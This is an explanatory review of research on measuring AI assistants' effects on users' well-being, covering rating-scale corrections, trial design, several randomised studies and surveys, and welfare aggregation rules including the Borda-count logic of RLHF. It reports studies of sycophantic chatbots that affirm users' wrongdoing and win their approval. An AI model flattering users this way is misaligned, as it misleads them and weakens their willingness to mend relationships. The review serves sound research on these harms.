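One user may call a fairly good life a 7 and another may call the same life an 8. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured such differences with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. For example, they showed people circles and asked them to rate how dark each one was, using the same slider from 0 to 100 on which they rated their lives. Among 3,358 online respondents, one person's ratings were roughly a straight-line function of another's:

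reported score = a + b × score on the average person's scale

Here, a shifts all of a person's answers up or down, and b stretches or compresses them. People who gave high ratings to the circles and other calibration questions also tended to rate their own lives highly. About three fifths of the variation in scale use appeared across different kinds of question.

Benjamin and colleagues found that correcting for differences in how people use rating scales barely changed how life satisfaction varied between demographic groups, but changed several of the results for anxiety. The correction mattered most for inequality, where removing both scale use and random error cut the variance in well-being by more than half. A developer who compared users' raw scores to find the worst off would therefore pick out some people who score low only because they rarely give high ratings.

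In an older correction, the anchoring vignette, people rate an invented person's life, and researchers use the answers to put people's ratings of their own lives on a common scale. But respondents may differ in their sympathy for the invented person or fill in details from their own lives. Having people rate circles avoids this problem, though it can't correct for habits specific to questions about life satisfaction.

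Panel data offer another correction, because comparing a person's answers over time cancels a if it stays constant. But the comparison doesn't cancel b, and a isn't fully constant. When some of the respondents answered again about seven weeks later, only about half of the variation in a had persisted, compared with nearly 90% for b. Random assignment is more dependable because it tends to put similar numbers of generous and sparing raters in each group.

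Researchers who average life-satisfaction scores also assume that a step from 4 to 5 is as large as one from 8 to 9. Economists call this assumption linearity, and the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, has designed a survey to test it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers to see how much the results depend on linearity. Modest departures from it rarely changed whether an effect was positive or negative, but they made comparisons of size unreliable. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that a chatbot lowers life satisfaction, but much less confident that it lowers it twice as much as another chatbot does.

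Change over time is harder to interpret. People often adapt, so their feelings recover after a loss or fade after a gain. This is a real change in how they feel, and a survey should record it. But people may also change their standards while feeling the same. A participant in the forum discussion *Shifts in subjective well-being scales* asks what to do after discovering that life can be much better than one had thought. An honest answer on the new scale might be 2 out of 10, which would look like a disaster although nothing had got worse. One reply says the evidence suggests such shifts don't happen over time, but that the topic isn't well understood.

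Chatbots could plausibly cause shifts of this kind. A woman who gets used to an endlessly patient assistant may start to rate her friends as poor listeners, even though they listen as well as before. In the 2017 paper, Benjamin and colleagues propose some checks. Researchers can have her rate the same invented situations in every survey and see whether the ratings change, or ask directly whether her friendships have improved since January and compare her answer with the change in her scores. They can also compare her answers with a physical measure, such as a biometric reading of stress. The economists describe the question-based checks as largely untested.

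Finally, people drop out, and they differ from those who stay. Suppose a chatbot lowers life satisfaction by one point in 200 of 1,000 users and has no effect on the rest, for a true average effect of −0.2. If half of the harmed users leave, the survey will include 100 harmed people among 900, and the measured effect will shrink to −0.11. Researchers can give extra weight to the remaining people who most resemble those who left, but this fails if the harm made people leave and didn't show in their earlier answers. It's better to offer larger payments to a random sample of those who left so that more of them respond. Researchers can also calculate how bad the result would be if everyone missing had done badly. A company that surveys people only inside its app makes the problem worse, because it loses survey responses from everyone who stops using the app.

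### Why small effects need large samples

The rule of thumb for sample sizes becomes simpler when researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation, which also puts effects on different scales in a common unit. An effect of d = 0.1 on life satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 2, is 0.2 points out of ten. When a trial has n people in each arm (the group with the assistant and the group without it), chance alone makes the difference between their averages vary with a standard error of √(2/n) in these units. To be significant at the 5% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar in 80% of trials, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

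d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d²

| Effect d | Points on a 0–10 scale | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 40,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires a sample four times as large. If an assistant lowered life satisfaction by one standard deviation, but only in the 2% of users who were susceptible, its average effect across all users would be the one in the last row.

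The number of people needed per arm also depends on the measure. With a reliability of 0.72, measurement noise shrinks an effect of 0.1 to 0.085, which raises the requirement from 1,600 to about 2,220. Measuring everyone before the trial lowers it, because researchers can then subtract the part of each later score that the earlier score predicts. If the two scores correlate at 0.6, the requirement falls by 36%, to about 1,420. If 30% of people drop out, the trial must start with about 2,030 per arm, assuming they drop out evenly across arms.

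Small trials often miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. With 100 people per arm, only a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations or more reaches significance. Most such trials would miss a true effect of 0.1, and the estimate from any that detected it would be nearly three times too large or more. An insignificant result from a trial this small is therefore very weak evidence that an assistant is harmless. Large companies run experiments on far more than 40,000 users, but they mostly record clicks. It is harder to find people who will still answer questions about their lives several months later.

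### One index or several numbers

Suppose a trial finds that an assistant gives users more free time but slightly weakens their family relationships. To say whether they are better off overall, somebody must weigh one against the other. In a 2012 paper, Benjamin and colleagues, including the economists Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball, propose getting the weights by asking the people concerned what trade-offs they would make.

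The method treats aspects of well-being as economists treat goods. In national accounts, statisticians multiply the quantity of each good by its price and add up the results, because prices show what an extra unit is worth to buyers. Family happiness has no price, so the index uses a person's marginal utility, the value she puts on a little more of an aspect:

Index = Σⱼ (∂u/∂wⱼ) × wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the user's level of aspect j, and its weight, ∂u/∂wⱼ, is how much her overall well-being u, as her own preferences define it, rises with a small increase in wⱼ. One survey measures the levels. In a second, she chooses between pairs of options, such as making her family slightly happier or having much more free time, with everything else equal. Enough of these choices reveal the relative weights. Suppose the assistant raises her free time by 6 points and lowers the quality of her family relationships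 by 1. With equal weights, she has a net gain of 5 points. If she values a point of family life as much as 8 points of free time, she has a net loss equivalent to 2 points of free time.

Benjamin and colleagues tried this with about 4,600 Americans and 136 aspects of well-being drawn from philosophy, psychology and economics. The well-being of oneself and one's family ranked first, life satisfaction eleventh, and how much of the time a person feels happy thirty-first. Feeling that one's activities are worthwhile got about twice the weight of not feeling anxious. A simple average of the four questions in the British survey, which include both, would weight them equally.

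Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, refined the method by starting each choice from the person's own ratings, such as a rise from 58 to 62. They collected over a million choices about 126 aspects from 3,358 people. (The abstract of another version gives over half a million choices from 896 people.) Aspects to do with family, money and health typically had 5 to 20 times the weight of the average aspect, while life satisfaction had only about twice the average weight. A developer who tracked only life satisfaction would thus be tracking something people would readily trade for other things.

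Status came near the bottom in both studies, perhaps because people give the answers that sound best. In the 2025 data, an aspect's social desirability explained 15% of the variation in weights. The earlier paper suggests that such questions may draw out the preferences people wish they had. That would be a flaw when forecasting behaviour, but it could help when measuring lasting interests.

Choosing the aspects is a bigger difficulty. By 2017, Benjamin and colleagues had collected over 2,000 candidates, and an index needs a list that covers everything that matters without counting anything twice. "How much you like your life" and "how much you enjoy your life" may be one aspect in two wordings. To detect such overlap, the economists suggest asking about the two together and checking whether the combined weight is smaller than the sum of the separate weights. People also struggle to imagine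 one aspect changing while the others stay the same. Someone who imagines a more meaningful life tends to imagine a happier one too, which inflates the weight on meaning.

Changing preferences are also a problem for the index. Marginal utilities shift as people's lives change, and an assistant may shift them directly. The 2012 paper fixes the weights at a starting date, as statisticians do with prices, which means measuring each user's well-being by her initial preferences. The weights are also accurate only for small changes. If a person prefers a balance of good things to extremes, a fall in the index after a large change still means she is worse off by her starting preferences, but a rise doesn't prove she is better off, so the index is safer for detecting harm than for claiming benefits.

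A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by reporting each aspect of well-being separately. Separate results show what went wrong, and an assistant that displaces users' friendships needs a different fix from one that weakens their skills. Readers, whose values differ, can then weigh the aspects themselves. In the 2025 study, Benjamin and colleagues found that weights vary far more within demographic groups than between them, so a developer couldn't infer a user's weights from her age or income.

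Reporting many aspects of well-being separately makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one at the 5% level is 64%. Requiring each result to pass a stricter threshold of 0.25% brings this back to about 5%, but nearly doubles the required sample, from 16/d² to 30/d². Researchers can avoid most of this increase by naming two or three main outcomes in advance. A manager who approves a launch after looking at 20 separate results has still weighed them somehow, even if nobody chose explicit weights. A developer can publish the separate results and then calculate the index with many different users' weights. If the index favors the assistant both for users who put family first and for those who put free time first, the choice of weights matters little. Otherwise, the developer can see which users the assistant may be serving poorly.

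## What studies of AI use have found about well-being over time

Researchers have run several randomised experiments on how chatbots affect their users. Most effects on well-being and social life are 0.2 standard deviations or smaller, and many are too close to zero to tell apart from chance. The experiments lasted from one conversation to a few weeks. Surveys of users have covered up to six months, but in surveys it is hard to separate the effects of AI use from people's reasons for using it.

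The results also depend heavily on the comparison group. A trial that compares one chatbot with another can show whether design affects well-being, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

### Comparing one chatbot with another

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

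In the first version of the paper, people assigned to either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, and personal topics slightly increased loneliness. The coefficients for loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. The estimates also controlled for how much people used the chatbot, even though the assigned version affected this, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. The paper's current abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

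The paper's best-known finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This finding is observational because the study did not assign how much people used the chatbot. Across all the groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that the season could explain both changes, since there was no group without a chatbot for comparison.

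Personal advice from a chatbot seems more likely to change someone's life than a chatbot's voice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight of the nine groups discussed their health, career or relationships with versions of the chatbot that differed in how cautious, practical and personalised they were, and the ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Participants followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice.

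Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a measure of well-being that combined ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.07 to 0.04, includes zero and makes a large average effect in either direction unlikely. Personalised advice left people 0.05 better off than impersonal advice, but no better off than a chat about hobbies. People who acted on the advice improved more than those who didn't, but so did people who acted on tips about their hobbies. Motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later.

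Serious harm to a few people might still not show up in the average. On short screening tests for depression and anxiety, about 6% to 8% of each group got markedly worse or crossed the threshold for clinical concern, and the groups didn't differ. But if the nine groups were of equal size, only about 256 people talked about hobbies, so the study could reliably detect only a rise from 7% to about 12% or more. A filter also removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one.

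### Flattery and the people around the user

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested a situation close to the first example in this account, in which a woman asks an assistant whether she was in the wrong in a quarrel. The researchers found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, publishing their analysis plans in advance (preregistration). After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it. They also trusted the model more, rated its replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again.

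The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. This may be how they discouraged people from making up with the other person, although the researchers tested this only in an exploratory analysis. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and people's stated intention to return. One conversation can't show whether people would come to rely on the model or whether their friendships would suffer.

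*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, most of which involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). Its preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot was also weaker, by 0.37 points (d = 0.19).

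The neutral and sycophantic groups spent equal amounts of time with other people, so the difference in social satisfaction seems to come from how they judged that time. On feeling understood, people in the neutral group rated the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. This may be only a shift in standards, but becoming less satisfied with one's friends is still a loss.

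Only one of the study's four main outcomes, the preference for advice from people, showed an effect. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot didn't differ from the neutral group in how well understood they felt by other people, how ready they were to admit that they might be wrong, or how highly they rated themselves. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though the researchers had specified it in advance. The sycophantic conversations felt better at the time, but participants' general mood was no different.

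Ibrahim and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with the *Science* paper. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral chatbot. The two papers used different measures, and someone can blame a friend no more than before but still be less willing to call her. The comparison may also matter. The neutral chatbot took no side, so this experiment isolates the effect of agreement. If the comparison models in the *Science* experiments pushed back against users, some of the effect there would come from the pushback.

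In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people spoke briefly to all three kinds of chatbot, which were unlabelled, and afterwards 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

### Comparing a chatbot with a person, or with no AI

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether a chatbot could ease loneliness as well as a stranger could. As UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports, they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted an unfamiliar first-year student, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another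 student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam was no better than journaling at easing loneliness, though students' mood was less negative after talking to Sam than after writing.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. With about 99 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, several times larger than most effects in this field, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from the chatbot. The researchers add that first-year students have plenty of people to meet, so a chatbot might help isolated older people more.

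In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away from people who already used it. The Stanford-led team recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84.4% of whom used it mostly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and one day in the other.

Loneliness in the 14-day group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group (p = 0.028, implying a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01). The 14-day group also met people in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). Emotional state, broader psychological well-being and working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. By then the 14-day group also felt more competent and more autonomous (0.18 each), although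 neither difference had been significant when the ban ended.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that even practical questions bring people together, and that an AI assistant removes the need to ask them. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have gotten from AI. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

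The trial's weakest point is its uneven dropout rate. By the end of the ban, about 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, against 14% of the 14-day group. The extra dropouts make up roughly 14% of the people who would have stayed in the one-day group had the rates been equal. They could explain the whole effect only if they ended up about 0.7 standard deviations (0.10/0.14) less lonely than those who stayed, which is unlikely. But the result is so close to the threshold for significance that a gap of less than 0.1 standard deviations would make it non-significant. The researchers got similar estimates after reweighting the data to allow for dropouts, which makes the finding more credible, but it still needs to be replicated.

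| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text against voice, and three kinds of topic | No significant effect of the assigned version |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302, one chat and a follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice against a chat about hobbies | Well-being 0.09 lower at once, no difference later |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405, one chat | Sycophantic against non-sycophantic AI | Less willingness to repair a conflict, more trust in the AI |
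| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic against neutral AI | Social satisfaction lower by d = 0.20, no difference in time with others |
| Li and colleagues | 296, two weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Loneliness fell only with the fellow student |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks and a follow-up two weeks later | 14 days without AI against one day | Loneliness lower by 0.10, no change in general well-being |

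Nothing in the table suggests that ordinary use makes the average adult miserable within a month. Some evidence points to benefits, mostly short-lived ones. Talking to GPT-4o about hobbies temporarily improved people's well-being, and Sam improved students' mood. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) cites an early finding that structured conversations with a chatbot can raise well-being, though this was measured only once, in a laboratory. Denton and colleagues mostly warn about long-term risks, but they also cite studies in which practising a difficult conversation with AI made people more confident in the real one. In other studies they cite, companion chatbots reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had a moderate social network. The trials omit most of what people use assistants for. Zhao and colleagues found no change in hours worked, but didn't establish how much people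 got done in those hours.

### Surveys and conversation logs

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of their use. According to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), about 70% said their lives were going well or very well, much as in surveys of the general public. Well-being had almost no relationship with how much time people spent with Claude, how many conversations they had or how long they had been users. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) reports that even the heaviest 1% of users showed no sign of lower well-being.

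People's approach to AI was more closely related to how they felt. Those who said they used it deliberately and felt in control of their use reported higher life satisfaction, better relationships and more confidence in their skills. Those who felt resigned to using it reported lower well-being. Deliberate use may do people good, or both answers may reflect the same outlook, since a person who feels in charge of her life will probably say that she is in charge of her AI use too.

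Over the six months, life satisfaction and relationships stayed about the same, while people's sense of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it fell by 0.27. Changes in Claude use didn't explain the decline, and people who used Claude more felt, if anything, slightly more capable. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which could temporarily lower their confidence.

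A quarter of the 18- to 24-year-olds said one of their skills had got worse since they began using AI, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported this didn't rate their capabilities any lower. The researchers suspect that many now count what they can do with AI's help among their own abilities. If so, asking people to rate their capabilities can't show whether they have lost a skill.

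Diario TI's *Anthropic* (2026) lists further limits the company acknowledges. The survey had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, didn't use validated scales, and over-represented heavy users and paying subscribers. Only 28% completed the second survey, and people who had cut down on Claude, perhaps because it was harming them, were more likely to drop out.

Findings on companion apps are less reassuring. In 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study of Character.AI users by Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that people who turned to the chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, and that lower well-being was linked to heavier use and to sharing more personal information. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters,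 so its users differ from people who use Claude for work, and many may have been lonely before they started using it.

A third kind of evidence comes from users' conversations. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential for disempowerment (distorted beliefs, values or actions) in fewer than one in a thousand. That is a share of conversations, not of users. Severe cases probably cluster in a small number of users, but if they were spread evenly, someone who starts three conversations a day, or over a thousand a year, could have up to about one severe case a year.

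Users gave thumbs-up ratings unusually often to conversations with moderate or severe potential. The experiments on sycophancy make this easier to interpret because they found a similar pattern. Participants preferred the flattering chatbot and trusted it more. Both the observational data and the randomised experiments indicate that approval in the moment can favour replies with worse consequences. Unlike the ratings, the experiments varied the replies while keeping everything else the same.

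### Why heavy use can look harmless when a break helps

In a survey, Claude users who spent more time with it seemed no worse off, but in another study, ChatGPT users felt less lonely after two weeks without AI. The choice of outcomes explains part of this difference. The break affected loneliness and contact with other people, but had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being. Similarly, life satisfaction, the survey's broadest measure, was unrelated to the amount of use. However, the survey also asked about relationships, and those answers were unrelated to the amount of use too.

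The survey also compared heavier use with lighter use, while the trial compared ordinary use with none. If a woman's first few questions of the day replace ones she would have asked her colleagues, the next fifty may not reduce her contact with people any further. Zhao and colleagues' data fit this explanation, because people who had spent more time on ChatGPT each day gained no more from the break than lighter users did. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, which is harder to reconcile with the survey, where length of time as a user made no difference.

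A survey of this size might also miss an effect as small as the trial's. If going from ordinary use to none is a change of two standard deviations in use among Claude's users, an effect of 0.10 over that change would appear in the survey as a correlation of about 0.05. With 2,192 people, a survey can reliably detect only correlations of about 2.8/√2,192 ≈ 0.06 or more. "Almost no relationship" is therefore compatible both with the loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found and with no effect at all.

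Selection can bias the correlation in either direction, which makes it even harder to interpret. People with interesting jobs and money for a subscription may use Claude heavily and also be happier, which would hide any harm from using it. Lonely people may talk to chatbots because they are lonely, which would make a harmless product look harmful. The first bias is more plausible in a survey weighted towards paying subscribers, and the second in a study of companion apps. This may partly explain why the survey found no link and the companion app study found a negative one.

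Reverse causation, the form the second of these biases takes over time, could explain Fang and colleagues' finding about heavy users. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events. A participant whose relationship ends in the second week may spend more time with the chatbot in the third and finish the month lonelier, without the chatbot having caused the loneliness. Random assignment rules out this explanation for Zhao and colleagues' result.

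Expectations are a bigger problem in the abstention trial. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks or for a day, and many people believe that a break from technology is good for them. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for keeping to the ban, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and may have felt proud of finishing. Pride would also explain why they felt more competent and autonomous afterwards. But if they had expected a general improvement, they should have reported better moods too, and they didn't. The one-day ban also gave the comparison group some experience of abstaining. Expectations could have inflated the result, but they don't easily explain the whole pattern. They matter less in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, where participants didn't know which version of the chatbot they had.

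The trial also has a selection problem, because it accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who valued AI more than that, whether because they got a great deal out of it or because they felt unable to go without it. The average effect of a break on all ChatGPT users could therefore be smaller or larger than the trial found.

Funding doesn't predict the results very well in this small set of studies. Anthropic sells Claude, and its reassuring result about time spent has had no outside review, but the same survey also found an unflattering decline among young adults. OpenAI's employees co-wrote the paper that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* reports that OpenAI also helped pay the participants in the abstention trial, although the researchers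 say the company had no part in the design or analysis. The government institute found neither harm nor benefit. Funding could still influence which questions a company asks, and outsiders can't count the studies it decides not to publish.

The trial is better evidence than the survey on whether a break reduces loneliness, because only the trial changed people's use. But the trial is a single preprint that found a small effect. The survey is useful mainly as evidence against the stronger claim that time spent with an assistant is in itself a sign of harm. Together, these studies give developers very little evidence for capping everyone's daily minutes.

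### From weeks to years

No study has yet shown what using an assistant for several years does to a person's well-being. The longest of the studies above lasted six months and had no comparison group. The tr results can't simply be projected forwards. In the abstention trial, the gap in time spent socialising widened by about 0.024 standard deviations a day. At that rate, it would reach nearly nine standard deviations in a year, which is impossible, so it must level off. That might happen after three weeks, once people have caught up with their friends, or after months in which they form new habits.

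People with older accounts benefited more from abstaining, which hints that the effects of AI accumulate. But people who signed up for ChatGPT early differ from those who joined last year in age, work and enthusiasm for technology, and they chose when to start. The effect of abstaining also isn't simply the reverse of the effect of adopting. Someone who has relied on an assistant for three years may have let friendships lapse that two weeks without it won't restore, in which case the trial would understate the harm. It would overstate the harm if he enjoyed the novelty of asking people for help but tired of it by the second month.

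None of these trials tested whether people lost skills. They asked participants how competent they felt, which Anthropic's survey suggests is a poor guide to actual skill. The year-long study of cancer specialists that Denton and colleagues cite is closer to what a developer would need, but findings about doctors at work can't be assumed to apply to students or to people seeking advice about a marriage.

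The chatbots in the trials were also simpler than the ones people use now. The trials by Fang and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues, and Ibrahim and colleagues all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot kept no memory between conversations, but participants still felt increasingly understood by it. Luettgau and colleagues gave theirs only some questionnaire answers, and they suspect that an assistant with a long memory of its user would have more influence. Greater influence would make harmful advice more dangerous and good advice more useful, and their data can't show which effect would be larger.

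The participants were mostly adults in the United States and Britain and students in Canada. The studies included few children, people in acute distress or isolated older people, although these groups may have the most to gain or lose. Trials that randomise individuals also don't measure what changes when a person's friends start using an assistant too. For example, a participant who gave up ChatGPT in the summer of 2026 could still ring her sister for a recipe, but her sister might be less able to help if she also relied on an assistant.

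Trials of new users are also becoming harder to run. Zhao and colleagues note that such trials need people who don't yet use AI, and there are fewer of them every year. Paying people to stop using AI for two weeks is feasible, but few would give up an assistant for five years, and those who did would be very unusual. A company could instead vary one feature, such as memory or warmth, and follow users for as long as they kept using the assistant.

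## Combining the interests of different users

Suppose a company makes its assistant warmer and follows its users for a year. Out of every 100 users, 95 rate their lives 0.1 points higher on a ten-point scale than they would have with the old version. The other five drift away from their friends and rate their lives 1.5 points lower. If everyone has to get the same version, the company must decide whether many small gains outweigh a few large losses. An aggregation rule settles this by combining everyone's interests into a single score.

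### The main rules and a launch decision

The simplest rule is the mean. If uᵢ is the well-being of user i and n is the number of users, the score is

W = (1/n) Σ uᵢ

The warmer version raises the mean by (95 × 0.1 − 5 × 1.5)/100 = 0.02, so the company launches it. If the company counts each point of loss double, the change becomes (9.5 − 15)/100 = −0.055, and the company keeps the old version. It would do the same for any weight on losses above about 1.27 (9.5/7.5), and it cannot determine the right weight by measuring well-being.

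Counting losses double protects everyone who loses, including people whose lives are going very well. Prioritarians instead give extra weight to people who are badly off:

W = (1/n) Σ g(uᵢ)

Here g is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, so a point is worth more to the total when it goes to someone at 3 than to someone at 8. A stricter rule, maximin, which economists adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice, considers only the position of the worst-off person:

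W = min uᵢ

A company can also maximise the mean but reject any policy that leaves someone below a floor f:

maximise (1/n) Σ uᵢ, subject to uᵢ ≥ f for every i

People who are already below the floor need a further condition, such as that no policy may make them worse off.

The last three rules depend on how well off people were to begin with. In the table, the 95 winners start at 7, the floor is 5, and the starting level of the five losers varies.

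| Rule | Losers start at 9 | Losers start at 7 | Losers start at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Losses count double | Keep old version | Keep old version | Keep old version |
| Mean of square roots | Launch | Launch | Keep old version |
| Worst-off person | Launch | Keep old version | Keep old version |
| Floor at 5 | Launch | Launch | Keep old version |

Each rule has consequences that many people would reject. Under the mean, a few users can suffer any amount if enough others gain a little. Maximin rules out a large gain for millions if the worst-off person loses a hundredth of a point. With a floor, a fall from 5.1 to 4.9 prevents a launch, while a fall from 9 to 5.1 only lowers the mean.

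The rules also differ in the data they need. A trial shows how scores are spread among people with the new version and among people without it. That is enough to compare means, means of square roots, or the numbers of people scoring below 5. Counting losses double also requires knowing how each person would have scored with the other version, which nobody can observe. Researchers can estimate losses only for subgroups, such as users who live alone. Maximin depends on the single lowest score, which in a survey of thousands may come from someone who misread the question. The average of the lowest tenth of scores would be more stable.

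### What has to be comparable between people

To use the mean, the company must assume that one point is the same amount of well-being for everyone, but it doesn't need to know who is better off. If one user habitually rates everything a point too high, the extra point is added to both versions and doesn't affect the difference between them. To use maximin, the company must know who is worst off, but not by how much. The square-root rule requires comparing both the size of a point and the level of well-being across users, and a floor requires that 5 means the same for everyone.

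Some economists have denied that anyone can scientifically compare how well off different people are, because nobody can observe another person's feelings. People still make these comparisons all the time, as parents do when they decide which child is more upset. Benjamin and colleagues' calibration questions, such as rating the darkness of circles, can partly correct for differences in how people use rating scales. This correction matters most for maximin, which depends on identifying the worst off. However, it assumes that people who rate circles alike and give their lives the same score are about equally well off, which can't be confirmed from the circle ratings.

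### What Arrow's theorem forbids

A developer might try to avoid these comparisons by asking people only to rank the options. Suppose a third of users rank a warm assistant first, a neutral one second and a blunt one last. Another third rank them neutral, blunt, warm, and the rest rank them blunt, warm, neutral. Two thirds then prefer warm to neutral, two thirds prefer neutral to blunt, and two thirds prefer blunt to warm, so each option loses to another in a majority vote.

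In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has some such defect. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
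- The group's ranking doesn't simply copy one person's.

Arrow's theorem is narrower than people often assume. *MixDPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, cites it to support the claim that no single rule can fully represent plural values. But the theorem doesn't cover the mean, maximin or a floor, because these rules use comparable amounts of well-being and not just rankings. It also doesn't rule out majority voting between two options. Even with three, majority preferences can't form a circle if everyone sees the options as points on a line from blunt to warm and prefers those closer to their own favourite. A developer can also knowingly give up one of the theorem's conditions, and preference-based training in effect gives up the second.

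### The rule hidden in preference-based training

The reward model in RLHF gives each reply one score, even when the people who compared the replies disagreed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman. The Borda count of reply a is its average chance of beating another reply:

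BC(a) = (1/m) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here m is the number of possible replies and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people prefer a to b.

The proof relies on how training fits the scores. The usual model predicts that a rater picks reply a over reply b with probability e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b)), where s is the score. With unlimited data and a separate score for every reply, training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the replies by their actual win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the underlying identity already appeared in the work of the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

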